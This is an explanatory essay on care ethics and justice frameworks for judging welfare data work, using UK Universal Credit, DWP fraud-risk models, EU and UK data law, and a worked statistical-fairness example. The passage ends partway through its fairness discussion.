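# Care ethics and justice frameworks in public-sector data work and AI

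## Welfare data work and two ways of judging it

Data work in a public service means producing, entering, correcting, interpreting and using records about the people who depend on that service. In welfare offices, most of this work falls to staff who also interview claimants (people who apply for or receive a benefit or service), decide what they are owed, and help them. Computers now do part of the work, from looking up a wage to estimating the chance that a request is fraudulent. Two traditions of moral and political thought offer different ways to judge data work. Care ethics starts from people's dependence on one another, and its test is how well an act meets a particular person's needs. Justice frameworks are based on rights, equal treatment, fair distribution or accountability.

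Data work has grown along with datafication. In *Lupauksellisista mielikuvastoista datatyön käytäntöjen mutkikkuuteen*, an account of fieldwork in Finnish health and social services, Alastalo, Lehto and Iisakka (2026) define datafication as turning information into data that people can mine and analyse, and so into a source of new knowledge and value. They add that data are never a ready-made raw material. Somebody has to choose what a form will cover, enter the answers, spot mistakes and judge what an entry means.

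### The path of a benefit claim

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. It is a convenient example because almost every step of a claim leaves a record. The Resolution Foundation (2026), a think tank, estimated that by April 2026 about 8.5 million adults and 6.5 million children would live in households receiving it, roughly a quarter of everyone below pension age. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the benefit in England, Scotland and Wales.

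A claim starts with an online form. According to the government's guide, *How to claim*, the applicant must give details of rent, earnings, savings, childcare costs, other benefits and any health condition that affects their work. Rosie Mears and Sophie Howes reconstructed the screens one by one for *You reap what you code* (2023), a study from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). Each completed task appears in an online journal with a time stamp and the claimant's name.

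The form collects data only on the points its designers thought to include. Single private renters under 35 without children normally get a lower rate of housing support, but the law exempts, among others, people who have spent three months in certain homeless accommodation. When Mears and Howes wrote, the form had no question about this. An official filled in the exemption field later, and claimants had to know the rule and volunteer the fact. A 29-year-old woman who had come out of supported homeless accommodation received the lower rate and built up more than £2,000 of arrears. The House of Lords had held in 2004 that the department is responsible for asking the right questions and the claimant for answering them as best they can.

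Next, the claimant proves their identity, online or at an appointment, and usually meets a work coach to agree a "claimant commitment", a list of what they must do in return for the money. The coach turns this conversation about the claimant's working life into data entries, such as 35 hours of job search a week and up to 90 minutes' travel. The claimant must then accept the list in their online account, but some people wrongly believe that agreeing at the meeting was enough. CPAG reports that in 2022 the department refused 6 per cent of claims because the claimant had not accepted the commitment. Officials could also pick "failure to attend appointment" from a drop-down menu as the reason for a refusal, although missing the first evidence interview is not in itself a legal ground for refusal. CPAG estimates that such refusals accounted for up to 11 per cent of claims in 2019.

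The journal also serves as the case note, the running record of what people did and said, and both claimants and officials write in it. *Manage your Universal Credit claim after you apply*, another government guide, tells claimants to use it for reporting job applications and for general questions. Staff have to work out whether a message about a wrong payment is a grumble or a formal application to have the decision changed, and CPAG found that claimants had no way of marking a message as a formal application. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes another use of the messages, in which a model predicts from their wording whether the writer may be at risk of harm, so that staff can reply sooner.

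A register match, an automatic comparison with records that another agency holds, sets the monthly Universal Credit payment. Every day DWP sends the tax office a list of claimants in work and gets back what their employers have reported paying them. Each pound of earnings, above an allowance that some claimants have, reduces the award by 55p. *Universal Credit and employers*, the guidance for firms, explains that employers need not know that a worker claims the benefit. A payroll entry made for tax purposes is therefore also used as a welfare record, and an error in it can make the payment wrong. An adviser told CPAG of an employer who reported a worker's pay for the year to date as one month's pay, so the feed showed £12,723. Another claimant received his final wages and redundancy money on 28 June 2021 and applied two days later, but DWP still counted the money and paid him nothing for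 the first month. Claimants in this position must work out whether the employer, the tax office or DWP made the error, and each may blame the others.

The first payment usually arrives five weeks after the claim. A claimant who cannot wait may request an advance, which is a loan against future payments. DWP gives each request a risk score, a number that estimates from recorded characteristics how likely a case is to have some feature such as fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. Requests it classes as high risk go to an employee before any money is paid. Risk scores are also used for purposes other than detecting fraud. *The Datafied Welfare State* (Dencik, 2021) describes a tool at Bristol's council that scored every child and young person in the city for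 the likelihood of exploitation, by comparing their families with those of earlier victims.

The data work continues after an award because the department may review a claim at any time. According to *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, the claimant must send identity documents and unedited bank statements and take part in a phone appointment, or payments can stop. Payments may then rise, fall or stay the same. The main programme reviewed more than a million claims between 2022 and March 2025, using reviewers from both the department and a contractor, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In a review, purchases and transfers that people made for everyday reasons become evidence about entitlement. Claimants can ask the department to reconsider any decision they disagree with.

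### Systems that advise and systems that decide

The officials on this path are caseworkers, meaning public employees or contracted workers who assess and assist people who depend on a service. Most of them have some discretion to decide how a rule applies to a particular case, though software can reduce that discretion. In *McCully (2020), in What is the “Digital Welfare State”?*, Lupita Svensson, a social work lecturer at Lund University, describes how Swedish law on financial aid had given social workers wide discretion because it required them not to generalise. She argues that the same individual assessments were no longer possible once programmers turned the law into code.

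Much therefore depends on whether a system advises or decides. The advances model only flags requests for an employee, who approves or declines each one without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent it. DWP mixes other requests into the employee's cases as a control. The earnings match, by contrast, decides the payment. Ordinarily an award can change only through a fresh decision that the claimant can identify and challenge, but the law lets the tax office's figures alter the payment without one, unless the claimant disputes the figures and asks for a decision.

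A system's official description does not always show which sort it is. A better test is whether a caseworker can in practice reach a different result. Under a scheme called risk-based verification, a commercial algorithm sorted benefit applicants into risk groups. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2020) explains that the rules forbade moving anyone to a lower group. A caseworker who could see that the algorithm had wrongly rated an applicant high risk still had to treat that person as high risk.

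Even purely advisory flags do harm when they are wrong. A false positive is a case that a system flags although the feature it is meant to detect is absent, which here means an honest request classed as high risk. The false-positive rate is the share of all honest requests that are wrongly flagged. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. DWP states that its model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, but nobody can tell from that ratio alone how many flags are wrong. About 9 flags in 100 would be right if 3 per cent of the sample were fraudulent, and about 90 if 30 per cent were.

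DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), allows comparisons between groups. The model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but employees confirmed those flags only 0.58 times as often. It flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. Employees confirmed about the same share of flags in both groups, but even with this similar accuracy per flag, a request from a non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. DWP judged the overall concern minimal, noting that flagged requests that staff then approved were delayed by a median of one day, and committed to retraining the model.

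These figures rest on a weak measure of accuracy. The department counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the advance, so a flag on an honest applicant counts as correct if the employee wrongly refuses them. Because the model learns from past outcomes, such mistakes could also enter the training data for a later version.

Before it introduced the model, DWP required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, which put the burden of proof on everybody. The model's score moves that burden onto fewer people. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that, in return, DWP directly saved less than £5 million over three years, when staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests.

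### What care ethics and justice frameworks ask

A case that advisers reported to CPAG in May 2022 shows how the same file can be judged under the two traditions. A man had cared for his mother until she died. His carer's allowance stopped, so he and his partner applied for Universal Credit and attended the commitments meeting, where an official told him to accept his commitment in the journal. He then lost his phone, missed the message and did not accept in time, so the department refused the claim.

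Care ethics, which Carol Gilligan, Joan Tronto and Annemarie Mol developed in different ways, begins with the man and his situation. A care ethicist would ask whether anyone noticed that a recently bereaved applicant had fallen silent, and who was responsible for finding out why. They would also ask whether the response suited him (a phone call to his partner, say, instead of another message to an account he was not reading) and whether he had any chance to say if the help had worked. On this view the refusal is a failure even if every official followed the guidance, because a visible need went unmet. This standard is demanding because it requires time, continuing contact and enough discretion for caseworkers to act on what they learn.

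A justice framework begins with what the department owes the applicant and anyone else in his position. The regulations waive the acceptance requirement where exceptional circumstances make it unreasonable, so the first question is whether an official considered the waiver. The next questions are what reasons he was given and how he could contest them. Mears and Howes work in this tradition, testing each stage of a claim for transparency, procedural fairness and lawfulness. Other versions look across many claims, because a kind work coach could rescue this applicant without changing the wider pattern. They focus on whether people with poor English or no reliable phone lose more claims than others, and who is accountable if they do.

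### Four meanings of "care"

"Care" has several meanings that are easily confused in these discussions. It can mean the moral theory just described. It can also mean a public service, such as health care or social care, and some people extend this to the whole benefits system. A participant in an official review of Universal Credit, quoted by the Resolution Foundation, called social security "the proof that people do care for each other", but added that the British version was not working as it should. Care can also mean a worker's patience and attention towards the person they are serving. Finally, it can mean the upkeep of records. Alastalo and colleagues use "data care work" to mean maintaining data quality, which unstable systems, wrong entries and lack of time make difficult.

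An office can practise care in one of these senses without practising it in another. A clerk who corrects an understated wage takes good care of the record, but the correction lowers the family's payment. A social care service may employ attentive people but give them only ten minutes per visit. Care in one sense is therefore little evidence of care in the others, and a well-kept database is no evidence that its use is acceptable under care ethics.

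### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can show what a principle implies and whether two demands are compatible. To find out how often welfare offices meet either demand, researchers have to study the offices and the people who deal with them.

Fieldwork, meaning observation and long interviews, is good for showing how things happen. By sitting in on meetings, Alastalo and colleagues noticed features of everyday data work that employees took for granted and struggled to describe in interviews. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. Interviews with so few people can reveal a problem and how it works, but not how common it is. Cases collected by advisers don't show how common a problem is either, because people seldom visit an adviser about a claim that went well.

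Court cases, inquiries and audits can establish what an agency did and whether it had the power to do it, sometimes from documents that no researcher could obtain. But courts hear only the disputes that someone brings, and a lawful decision may still leave a person without help. Surveys cover more people. *Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit* used responses from 1,514 claimants to identify which qualities of the process affect how just they think it is, though a process can feel just even when the benefit is miscalculated. Experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but they often use invented cases.

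Design pilots test a new tool in a working office or a similar setting and record how staff and claimants use it. They can show that a design is workable and reveal unforeseen faults. But pilots are usually short, and their staff are often volunteers with extra support, so good results may not hold in a wider roll-out.

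## What Gilligan, Tronto and Mol argued

Care ethics began in the 1970s with a dispute over how psychologists measure moral maturity. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist then at Harvard, argued that the standard measure was inaccurate for people who think about morality in terms of relationships. The American political theorist Joan Tronto later treated care as a question of how a society divides its caring work. Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher who does fieldwork in hospitals, described good care in practice and contrasted it with offering people choices. Gilligan makes a claim about how people reason, Tronto offers a political theory and Mol describes a practice, so evidence against one account may not weaken the other two.

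### Gilligan and the "different voice"

Lawrence Kohlberg, Gilligan's senior colleague, held that moral judgement develops through six stages in a fixed order. At stages one and two, children judge fairness by their own needs, first by what gets them punished and then by what they can get in exchange. At stages three and four, people appeal to shared conventions, first to what pleases or helps those around them and then to law and social order. At stages five and six, they reason from principles, such as equality, that they would apply to anyone. Interviewers placed people on the scale by presenting them with invented dilemmas and scoring the reasons they gave, whatever they decided.

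Gilligan's article *In a Different Voice* (1985) dates from 1977 and shares its title with her 1982 book. In it, she objected that Kohlberg had derived the sequence from a long-term study of males only. Women typically came out at stage three. She found it paradoxical that the qualities people traditionally praised in women, their care for others and sensitivity to others' needs, marked them as morally immature.

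In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his wife, who is dying of cancer, and the druggist will not lower the price. Should Heinz steal it? *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter of her 1982 book, compares the answers of two eleven-year-olds from the same class.

Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug. He reasoned that a life is worth more than money, and that the druggist can earn the money later from other customers but Heinz cannot get his wife back. He described the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expected a judge to agree with his solution. He scored between stages three and four on Kohlberg's scale.

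Amy said that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he might borrow the money. If he stole the drug, she said, he might go to jail, and then nobody could get more of it if his wife fell ill again. She thought Heinz and the druggist should talk until they found another way. The interviewer kept repeating the questions, and Amy grew less sure of herself. She scored between stages two and three, a full stage below Jake.

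Gilligan argued that Jake considered whether Heinz should act, while Amy assumed that he must and considered how. In Gilligan's reading, Amy thought the druggist was wrong not to respond to a dying woman, and she wanted to repair what Gilligan called a "web of relationships". Amy's proposals can be criticised for ignoring the terms of the puzzle, since in Kohlberg's standard wording Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and has asked to pay later. But real cases seldom rule out every alternative, and looking for one that others have missed is a useful skill in a welfare office.

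The contrast between the children was also less fixed than many retellings suggest. In a reply to her critics, reprinted in Larrabee's *An Ethic of Care* (1993), Gilligan reported on new interviews with both children at fifteen. Each now raised both ways of thinking about Heinz, though in a different order. Amy had moved up a full stage on the scale by solving the problem in terms of justice. Jake now saw two people whose actions could be interpreted differently, but this did not raise his score.

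Gilligan regards another study as the cornerstone of the book. After the US Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, she interviewed women in early pregnancy who were considering one. Gilligan (2017) recalled in *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"* that she asked each woman how she framed the decision and what moral problem, if any, she saw in it. Many called what they themselves wanted "selfish" and thought it good to do what others wanted. Gilligan traced a path from self-protection, through self-sacrifice, to care that includes oneself, so she does not equate mature care with selflessness. By her standard, an office that exhausted its caseworkers to help its claimants would still be failing at care.

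### Tests of the gender claim

Gilligan argued that Kohlberg's scoring misread a coherent way of moral reasoning, and that women use this reasoning more than men do. Readers often conflate the two claims. She wrote in 1982 that theme, not gender, identifies the different voice, and that its link with women was an observation with exceptions. But she also defended the link in the reply that Larrabee reprinted, calling the focus on care "characteristically a female phenomenon in the advantaged populations that have been studied".

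The first large test was Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of studies that used Kohlberg's scale, which reported very few differences between the sexes. Gilligan objected that the scale measures how well people reason about justice when an interviewer asks them to, whereas she wanted to know which considerations they raise on their own. She cited two dissertations that addressed her question more directly. Sharry Langdale studied 144 males and females of similar class and education and found significant sex differences in their use of justice and care considerations. Kay Johnston asked 60 children aged eleven and fifteen to solve the problems in Aesop's fables. Both girls and boys could solve them using either justice or care, but they differed in which approach they preferred, and the preference also varied by fable.

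In 2000, Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled the studies that had measured care and justice reasoning directly. They expressed the gap between the sexes as an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (male average − female average) ÷ standard deviation within each sex

A negative *d* means that women and girls scored higher. For care reasoning *d* was −0.28, and for justice reasoning it was 0.19. Both differences are in the direction Gilligan described, and both are small by the usual convention, which counts 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of −0.28 means that about 61 per cent of women score above the average man on care, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that the findings do not strongly support the idea that care reasoning is used predominantly by women,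 or justice reasoning predominantly by men.

According to Hyde's *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005), the care average is based on 160 reports and the justice average on 95. Results varied from study to study, and the study features that Jaffee and Hyde examined explained only 16 to 17 per cent of that variation. A later meta-analysis, *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), covered a related ability, noticing that a situation raises a moral issue. Across 19 studies, the average gap was again small, at 0.25 in women's favour.

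The evidence therefore supports a slight difference in emphasis between two groups that overlap heavily. It gives a manager no reason to expect a mostly female team to practise care ethics, and acting on the stereotype is harmful. Hyde cites an experiment in which Laurie Rudman and Peter Glick had evaluators rate applicants for a managerial job described as needing both technical skill and sensitivity to others' needs. The evaluators rated assertive women as much less hireable than equally assertive men (*d* = 0.92).

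Gilligan's other claim, that the scoring scheme missed something, still holds. She argued that one coherent example is enough to show this, and Amy's answer is such an example, as is Jake's at fifteen. Gilligan now says that the voice was different because it joined thought with emotion and the self with its relationships, not because it was associated with women. This research does not establish that reasoning from care leads to better decisions. Evidence that people think in a certain way does not show that they ought to, so defending care as an ethical standard requires further argument.

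### Tronto's phases of care

Tronto supplied much of that argument, beginning by dropping the link with gender. In a 1987 essay that Larrabee also reprinted, she suggested that the different voice might come from social position. People with little power, and people who do caring work, may learn to think in terms of need and response whatever their sex. She cited Robert Coles's conversations with Chicano and Native American children and John Langston Gwaltney's interviews with Black Americans, who voiced similar concerns. She called this evidence circumstantial and knew of nobody who had tested the idea with Gilligan's methods. A small gender gap is consistent with her hypothesis but does not confirm it.

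Tronto also had a strategic reason for rejecting the view of care as women's private morality: she warned that powerful people would treat it as an optional extra. Kohlberg had granted in reply to Gilligan that care was a moral matter, but he limited it to special obligations to family and friends, while justice covered what people owe to everyone. On that division, care ethics would hardly apply to a benefits office. Tronto replied that public rules determine what counts as private. Kohlberg's own example was a woman agonising over a divorce, and she would have had no such choice in a society whose shared norms ruled out divorce.

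Tronto and Berenice Fisher published a much wider definition of care in 1990. They defined it as "everything we do to maintain, continue, and repair our world" so that we can live in it as well as possible. That world includes people's bodies, selves and surroundings. The definition covers nursing and parenting, but also mending a road or correcting a database. It treats care as an activity, so a kind feeling that leads to no action does not count. It does not separate good care from bad. To do that, Tronto uses a sequence of phases, each with its own moral quality. Fisher and Tronto described four phases. Tronto matched them with qualities in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) and added a fifth phase in *Caring Democracy* (2013). The failures in the last column are invented examples.

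| Phase | What happens | Moral quality | A failure in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Somebody notices a need | Attentiveness | Nobody reads a message about an eviction |
| Taking care of | Somebody accepts the task of meeting the need and works out what to do | Responsibility | Two teams each assume that the other will reply |
| Care-giving | Somebody does the hands-on work | Competence | An official replies at once but applies the wrong rule |
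| Care-receiving | The person responds, and the carer learns whether the help worked | Responsiveness | The office closes the case without asking the claimant |
| Caring with | People share care over time, so that others can count on it | Solidarity | Help depends on which official is on duty |

Some of these qualities are more demanding than their names suggest. Attentiveness takes training. In the interview *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), Tronto recalls queuing at a petrol station with her mother, a school nurse. Her mother noticed a bruise on another customer's face and concluded that somebody was abusing the woman, while Tronto had noticed nothing. Responsibility goes beyond formal duty, since an official may have no obligation to chase an unanswered letter but be the only person in a position to do it. Tronto counts competence as a moral quality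 because she does not think good intentions excuse bad work. She also blames those who make good work impossible, and her example in *Moral Boundaries* is an underfunded school that orders a teacher to teach mathematics he does not know. Responsiveness requires the carer to listen to how the other person describes their own position, because imagining oneself in that position can easily mislead.

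The fifth phase, "caring with", came from a reading group of political scientists who discussed the draft of *Caring Democracy* in 2012. They told Tronto that she had not yet explained how care was a political idea, and one of them suggested the phrase. She explains in Parra Jounou and Tronto that repetition changes care. In a good society, a driver who breaks down on the motorway expects somebody to stop, and that expectation is itself part of the care. A benefits office could do well on the first four phases in a particular case and still fail on the fifth if claimants had no grounds to expect the same care next time.

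Tronto uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for people benefiting from others' caring work without having to notice it or share in it. In *Caring Democracy* she describes the "passes" that excuse them, as when someone who earns the household's money feels excused from its hands-on care. The idea shifts attention from the character of individual carers to the people who assign the work. In a welfare agency, a director who shortens appointments may never meet a claimant, while the caseworker is held responsible for the result.

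For this reason Tronto holds that democratic politics should be largely about allocating responsibilities for care, and that everyone should take part in the decision. In Parra Jounou and Tronto, an interview, she suggests that whenever a government changes a policy, it should ask how the change would affect care. She also distinguishes care from the delivery of services. Money makes life easier, but somebody still has to turn it into meals and clean clothes, and a state that only hands out goods has not formed a relationship with anyone. By that standard, paying a benefit correctly and on time is necessary but not enough. In the same interview she insists on individual rights and due process of law, and she does not offer care as a replacement for rights. Virginia Held and others have gone further and tried to join care and justice in one theory.

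### Mol and the logic of care

For *The Logic of Care* (2008), Mol observed consultations at the diabetes outpatient clinic of a Dutch university hospital, interviewed patients and staff, and read advertisements and leaflets aimed at people with diabetes. She criticized the belief, then popular in health policy, that the way to improve care is to give patients more choice.

Mol uses "logic" for the reasoning built into a practice, which the people involved may never spell out. In the logic of choice, a professional sets out the facts and options, the patient decides according to their own values, and then somebody carries out the decision. The patient may be cast as a customer picking a product or as a citizen exercising a right. In both cases, whoever made the choice is responsible for the outcome.

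Life with type 1 diabetes does not follow that order. The body has stopped making insulin, so people inject it and try to balance it against food and exercise. Keeping blood sugar low and steady protects the eyes and nerves over time, but it raises the risk of a sudden drop that can leave a person confused or unconscious. Mol observed that neither doctor nor patient can know beforehand which target a particular person can live with, though a doctor could present this as a choice between two options. It depends on the person's job, their family and how their body behaves, which is often unpredictable. Doctor and patient try a target, see what goes wrong and adjust the dose, the mealtimes or the target itself, and facts and values emerge together as they do this.

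Mol calls this continuing adjustment "tinkering", a term she developed further with Ingunn Moser and Jeannette Pols in *Care in Practice* (2010), a collection of studies from clinics, homes and farms. Care in this sense is never delivered as a finished product. In her account, patients do much of the work because they measure their own blood sugar and inject their own insulin. When a reading is bad, the useful response is to ask what to try next, which blame makes harder.

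Mol opens the book with an ethics discussion about a man on a psychiatric ward who does not want to get out of bed. The question is whether the staff should respect his wish or make him get up. A psychiatrist suggests that somebody sit down beside him and ask what is wrong. As with Amy and the druggist, the suggestion changes the question, in this case to what the man needs. Leaving him alone and forcing him up are opposites in a debate about autonomy, but the staff would not find out what he needs by doing either. Mol is therefore not defending doctors who overrule their patients.

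Mol deliberately based her ideal on the best of what she saw in the clinic, so her book does not show how often the clinic met that ideal or whether tinkering improved anyone's health. The ideal may also fit welfare offices less well, because doctors and patients mostly want the same thing, while benefits officials both help claimants and check up on them. A claimant who admits to skipping job applications may therefore lose money, whereas a patient who admits to skipping injections gets a new plan.

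### One claim, three sets of questions

Suppose a claimant has agreed to search for work for 35 hours a week. His back pain comes and goes, and in one bad week he records only 12 hours. The official's screen allows only two responses: accept his reason or refer him for a sanction, a cut in his benefit.

A reader of Gilligan would distrust the two options, as Amy distrusted the choice between theft and death. The reader would ask how the office should respond to a man who is in pain and needs a job. She would also ask who else could help, such as his doctor or a former employer, and would want to hear him describe the problem in his own words before anyone categorized it.

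Tronto would look further up the organisation. She would ask whose task it was to notice the pain, whether that person had the time and authority to act, and whether anyone checked with the claimant afterwards. She would also ask who designed a screen with two options, and whether they ever have to face the people it affects.

Mol would treat the 35 hours as a guess about what this man could manage, and the bad week as new information about it. An official following the logic of care might try 20 hours for a fortnight, with applications by phone on bad days, and then revise the figure again with him.

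The answers can conflict. Tinkering requires frequent contact and detailed reports about the man's body and habits, but he may prefer a fixed rule and fewer questions. Tronto's principle of responsiveness would require the office to take that preference seriously, even though it makes the adjustment harder.

### From care ethics to data studies

Fisher and Tronto's wide definition made it possible to speak of caring for things. The philosopher Maria Puig de la Bellacasa took up this idea in her article *Matters of Care in Technoscience* (2011). The sociologist Bruno Latour had urged scholars to treat scientific facts and technologies as "matters of concern" by studying all the people and interests that sustain them. Puig de la Bellacasa proposed "matters of care" instead, because a person can be concerned about something without acting, while caring also means doing something about it, including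 the dull upkeep that few people notice. For her, care is a feeling, an obligation and a kind of work. In *Matters of Care* (2017) she asked who belongs to the "our" in "our world", and argued that good care is never neutral, because attending to some people and things means neglecting others.

A database fits this description well. It needs constant upkeep, some records get more attention than others, and the people who do the work rarely get credit for it. In 2024 Irina Zakharova and Juliane Jarke, introducing a collection of studies on care and datafication, proposed five moves for researchers:

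- **From technologies to care arrangements.** Researchers should study a tool together with the people who work with it and depend on it. For a fraud model, that means including the official who handles its flags and the claimant who waits.
- **From data science to data work.** Producing and correcting data deserves as much study as modelling does. Preeti Mudliar's contribution describes children in poor Indian families who carry out the biometric identity checks on which the household's food supplies depend.
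- **From technical to situated knowledge.** Whether data are good depends on what they are good for, and judging that takes knowledge of the setting they came from.
- **From harms to the politics of vulnerability.** Researchers should ask who decides that a group is vulnerable and what follows from the label. Vera Gallistl and Roger von Laufenberg studied AI fall detectors in a care home and found that the design rested on stereotypes of frail old bodies.
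- **Towards communities of care.** Researchers should help to build better arrangements as well as criticise existing ones. Daniel López-Gómez and Israel Rodríguez-Giralt did so as volunteers on a social networking app for older people in Spain during the Covid-19 pandemic.

These moves are a research programme that guides what scholars examine without predicting what they will find. The second needs particular caution in a welfare setting because it shifts care from the person to the record, and a well-kept record can still leave a family worse off. The fifth is the hardest to apply there. The older people in Spain could stop using the app if it did not suit them, while a claimant with no other income has to keep dealing with an office that can stop their payments.

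## Rights, fairness and data justice

Claimants who cannot leave a benefits office need another way to hold it to account, and theories of justice offer several. People who discuss public-sector AI often use "fairness" for three different frameworks. Lawyers judge a system by the rights of each person it affects. Statisticians and computer scientists work on statistical fairness, which sets measurable conditions on a model's outputs or errors across groups. Scholars of data justice examine whether the ways data systems make people visible, represent them and treat them are socially just. A system can meet the standards of one framework and fail those of another. For example, a fraud model with identical error rates for every ethnic group is still unlawful if no statute allows the agency to use the data.

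### Legal rights

If a model flags an honest applicant's request for an advance and an official then refuses it, the right to notice requires the office to tell her what it decided and that it used a model. The right to reasons lets her find the mistake, and the right to appeal puts her case before someone who can change the decision. Each right depends on the one before. For example, she needs to know the reasons before she can dispute them on appeal.

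The right to privacy limits what data a public agency may collect and combine, even where more data would improve its predictions. A Dutch court relied on this right in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a system that linked government records to look for fraud. Non-discrimination law forbids the agency from treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity or disability. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the agency cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

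Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to refuse someone a benefit clearly qualifies. The article allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies mostly need the last of these.

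The word "solely" could leave a loophole, because an agency could have an employee approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities therefore count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a risk rating that caseworkers may not lower looks much more like a decision than advice.

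British claimants now have a weaker version of this right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant decisions without human involvement if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system itself, much as product safety law does. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities are to use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to *Recital 58*, this is because people who apply for these benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. The legislators start from people's dependence, as care ethicists do, but respond by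 placing duties on organisations.

Those duties fall on two parties. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the welfare agency, must assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep logs and tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. A public agency must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

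These duties do not bind benefits agencies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date for benefits systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that introduced a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

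The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which would set out how developers can comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

A few of the Act's provisions already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned some forms of social scoring, such as penalising people for behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives. Agencies must also help their staff understand AI, although under the 2026 changes they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. The right to an explanation of an individual decision formally started in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems start in December 2027, so a claimant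 would struggle to use the right before then.

The main duties will not apply to some tools. The European Commission's examples of systems outside the benefits category include one that uses anonymised data to match people to suitable support services, and one that only selects the office or official who will assess an application. A fraud model that chooses claims for review is harder to classify, because it starts a process that may end a payment but does not itself decide eligibility. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such questions. Programs that only carry out rules written by people may not count as AI under the Act, however much they affect a payment.

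Poland's experience shows why simple programs need legal scrutiny too. From 2014 to 2019, its job centres used a rule-based algorithm to advise staff on sorting unemployed people into three groups with different obligations and different access to training and other help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the statute and found that it differed far more than was needed to turn legal language into code. The labour ministry and the employment services made many of the important choices out of public view, although earlier scholars had expected programmers and data analysts to gain power when law was turned into code. The government withdrew the tool after the Constitutional Tribunal found a procedural breach of data protection standards.

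This comparison depends on the legal principle that officials may do only what the law empowers them to do. The principle is definite enough for courts to enforce by annulling a decision, ordering a repayment or ending a scheme. But many claimants lack the time, knowledge or evidence to bring a case. Someone who sees only her own file may have no way of knowing that the office flags people like her twice as often as others. Her legal rights are also little help in judging whether the benefit is enough to live on.

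### Statistical fairness

Statistical fairness concerns group patterns of this kind. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. It has wrongly paid 2 per cent of the claims in group A and 5 per cent in group B. In both groups, a model flags for review 60 per cent of the wrong payments and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
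| Wrongly paid | 160 | 100 |
| Correctly paid | 7,840 | 1,900 |
| Wrong payments flagged | 96 | 60 |
| Correct payments flagged | 392 | 95 |
| Total flags | 488 | 155 |
| Flags as a share of claims | 6.1% | 7.75% |
| Flags that are right | 19.7% | 38.7% |

Whether this model is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Equal selection rates require it to flag the same share of each group, but it flags 6.1 per cent of group A (488 ÷ 8,000) and 7.75 per cent of group B (155 ÷ 2,000). Equal error rates require it to flag the same share of correct payments in each group and miss the same share of wrong ones. The model meets this condition, since it flags 5 per cent of correct payments and misses 40 per cent of wrong ones in both groups. Equal precision requires the same share of flags to be right in each group. The model fails this test badly, since about 20 per cent of its flags are right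 in group A and about 39 per cent in group B.

A better programmer could not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group's claims that are wrongly paid, known as its base rate. Let *t* be the share of wrong payments that the model catches and *f* the share of correct payments that it flags. Then:

flag rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

precision = *pt* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the flag rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example, that is 0.03 × 0.55, or 1.65 percentage points. The flag rates would be equal only if *t* equalled *f*, but then the model would flag wrong payments no more often than correct ones and be useless. Precision differs because group B has more wrong payments per hundred claims.

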